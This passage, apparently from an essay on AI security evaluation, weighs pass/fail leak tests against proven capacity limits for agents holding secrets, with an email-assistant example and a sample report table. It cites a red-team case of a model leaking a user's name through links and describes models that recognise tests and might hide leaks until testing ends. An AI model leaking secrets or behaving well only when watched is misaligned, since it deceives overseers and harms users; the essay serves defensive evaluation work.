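Pass/fail tests are also easier to set up. The evaluator plants a string and looks for it, without having to estimate how likely each possible value of the owner's real secret is. This advantage is limited because min-entropy capacity doesn't require those probabilities either, and because the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a leak. A bad rule for deciding this can hide a leak.

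Red-team testers can find channels that the designer forgot. Ayush Paul demonstrated that Claude could leak a user's name through a sequence of links, which a calculation based only on Claude's written replies would have missed. A proof covers only the outcomes its author listed. A successful attack can reveal a missing outcome, but the list may still be incomplete even if every attack fails.

The strongest practical argument for pass/fail tests is that a useful agent's capacity is often too large to help anyone choose between systems. A 200-token reply can carry about 3,300 bits whichever model writes it. In the browser tests without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7 percent against Opus 5. That difference matters to an operator choosing between the two models, but a bit count would not show it because their capacities would be identical.

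A large capacity can still be informative when the secret is large. A single 3,300-bit reply can't carry a terabyte of model weights, even if the model tries to send them. But when an agent that writes free text holds a short secret, there is no useful limit, and the secret's safety depends on the model resisting attacks.

That resistance may differ between testing and real use, especially if the agent is misaligned. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behavior. A misaligned agent that recognized a leak test could keep the secret until the test was over.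 A limit based on counting outputs would hold in both testing and real use.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends treating benchmarks with the same suspicion as any other system that makes security claims, "because the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure".

### What a combined report would contain

Suppose the email assistant sends one of four approved texts to each of eight contacts every day. Ordinary software fixes the order and sending times, and attaches the API key to requests without showing it to the model. A combined report could look like this, with invented test results:

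| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Secrets, and the chance of guessing each beforehand | Reset code: 1 in a million. API key: 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| What the attacker sees and controls | Sees all eight replies; writes any of the incoming emails |
| Proven min-entropy capacity | Reset code: 16 bits per day. API key: 0 bits |
| Highest chance of guessing each after one day | Reset code: 6.6%. API key: unchanged |
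| Assumptions behind the limit | The assistant has no other way to send data; the software works correctly |
| Attacks tried | 60 scenarios, 20 adaptive attempts in each |
| Theft of a complete secret | No scenarios; upper limit 4.9% for similar scenarios |
| Harmful actions without a leak | Deleted email in 2 of 60 scenarios |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 71% with the defense, 94% without |

An evaluator can check the limit and the test results against each other. Suppose testers ran the assistant for 100 days, with a fresh code each day, and recovered the code on 30 of those days. A 16-bit limit allows a success rate of at most 6.6 percent, so something must be wrong with the list of outcomes or with the software. The evaluator should withdraw the limit until somebody finds the error.

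Zero successes don't justify lowering the limit. The 16 bits remain available to an attacker who finds a better method than the testers did, or to a misaligned assistant that behaved well during the test. If the owner considers a 6.6 percent chance too high, they can allow fewer distinguishable replies or make reset codes expire sooner. After two days the limit would be 32 bits, more than the whole code contains, so the report also has to state how long each code remains valid.
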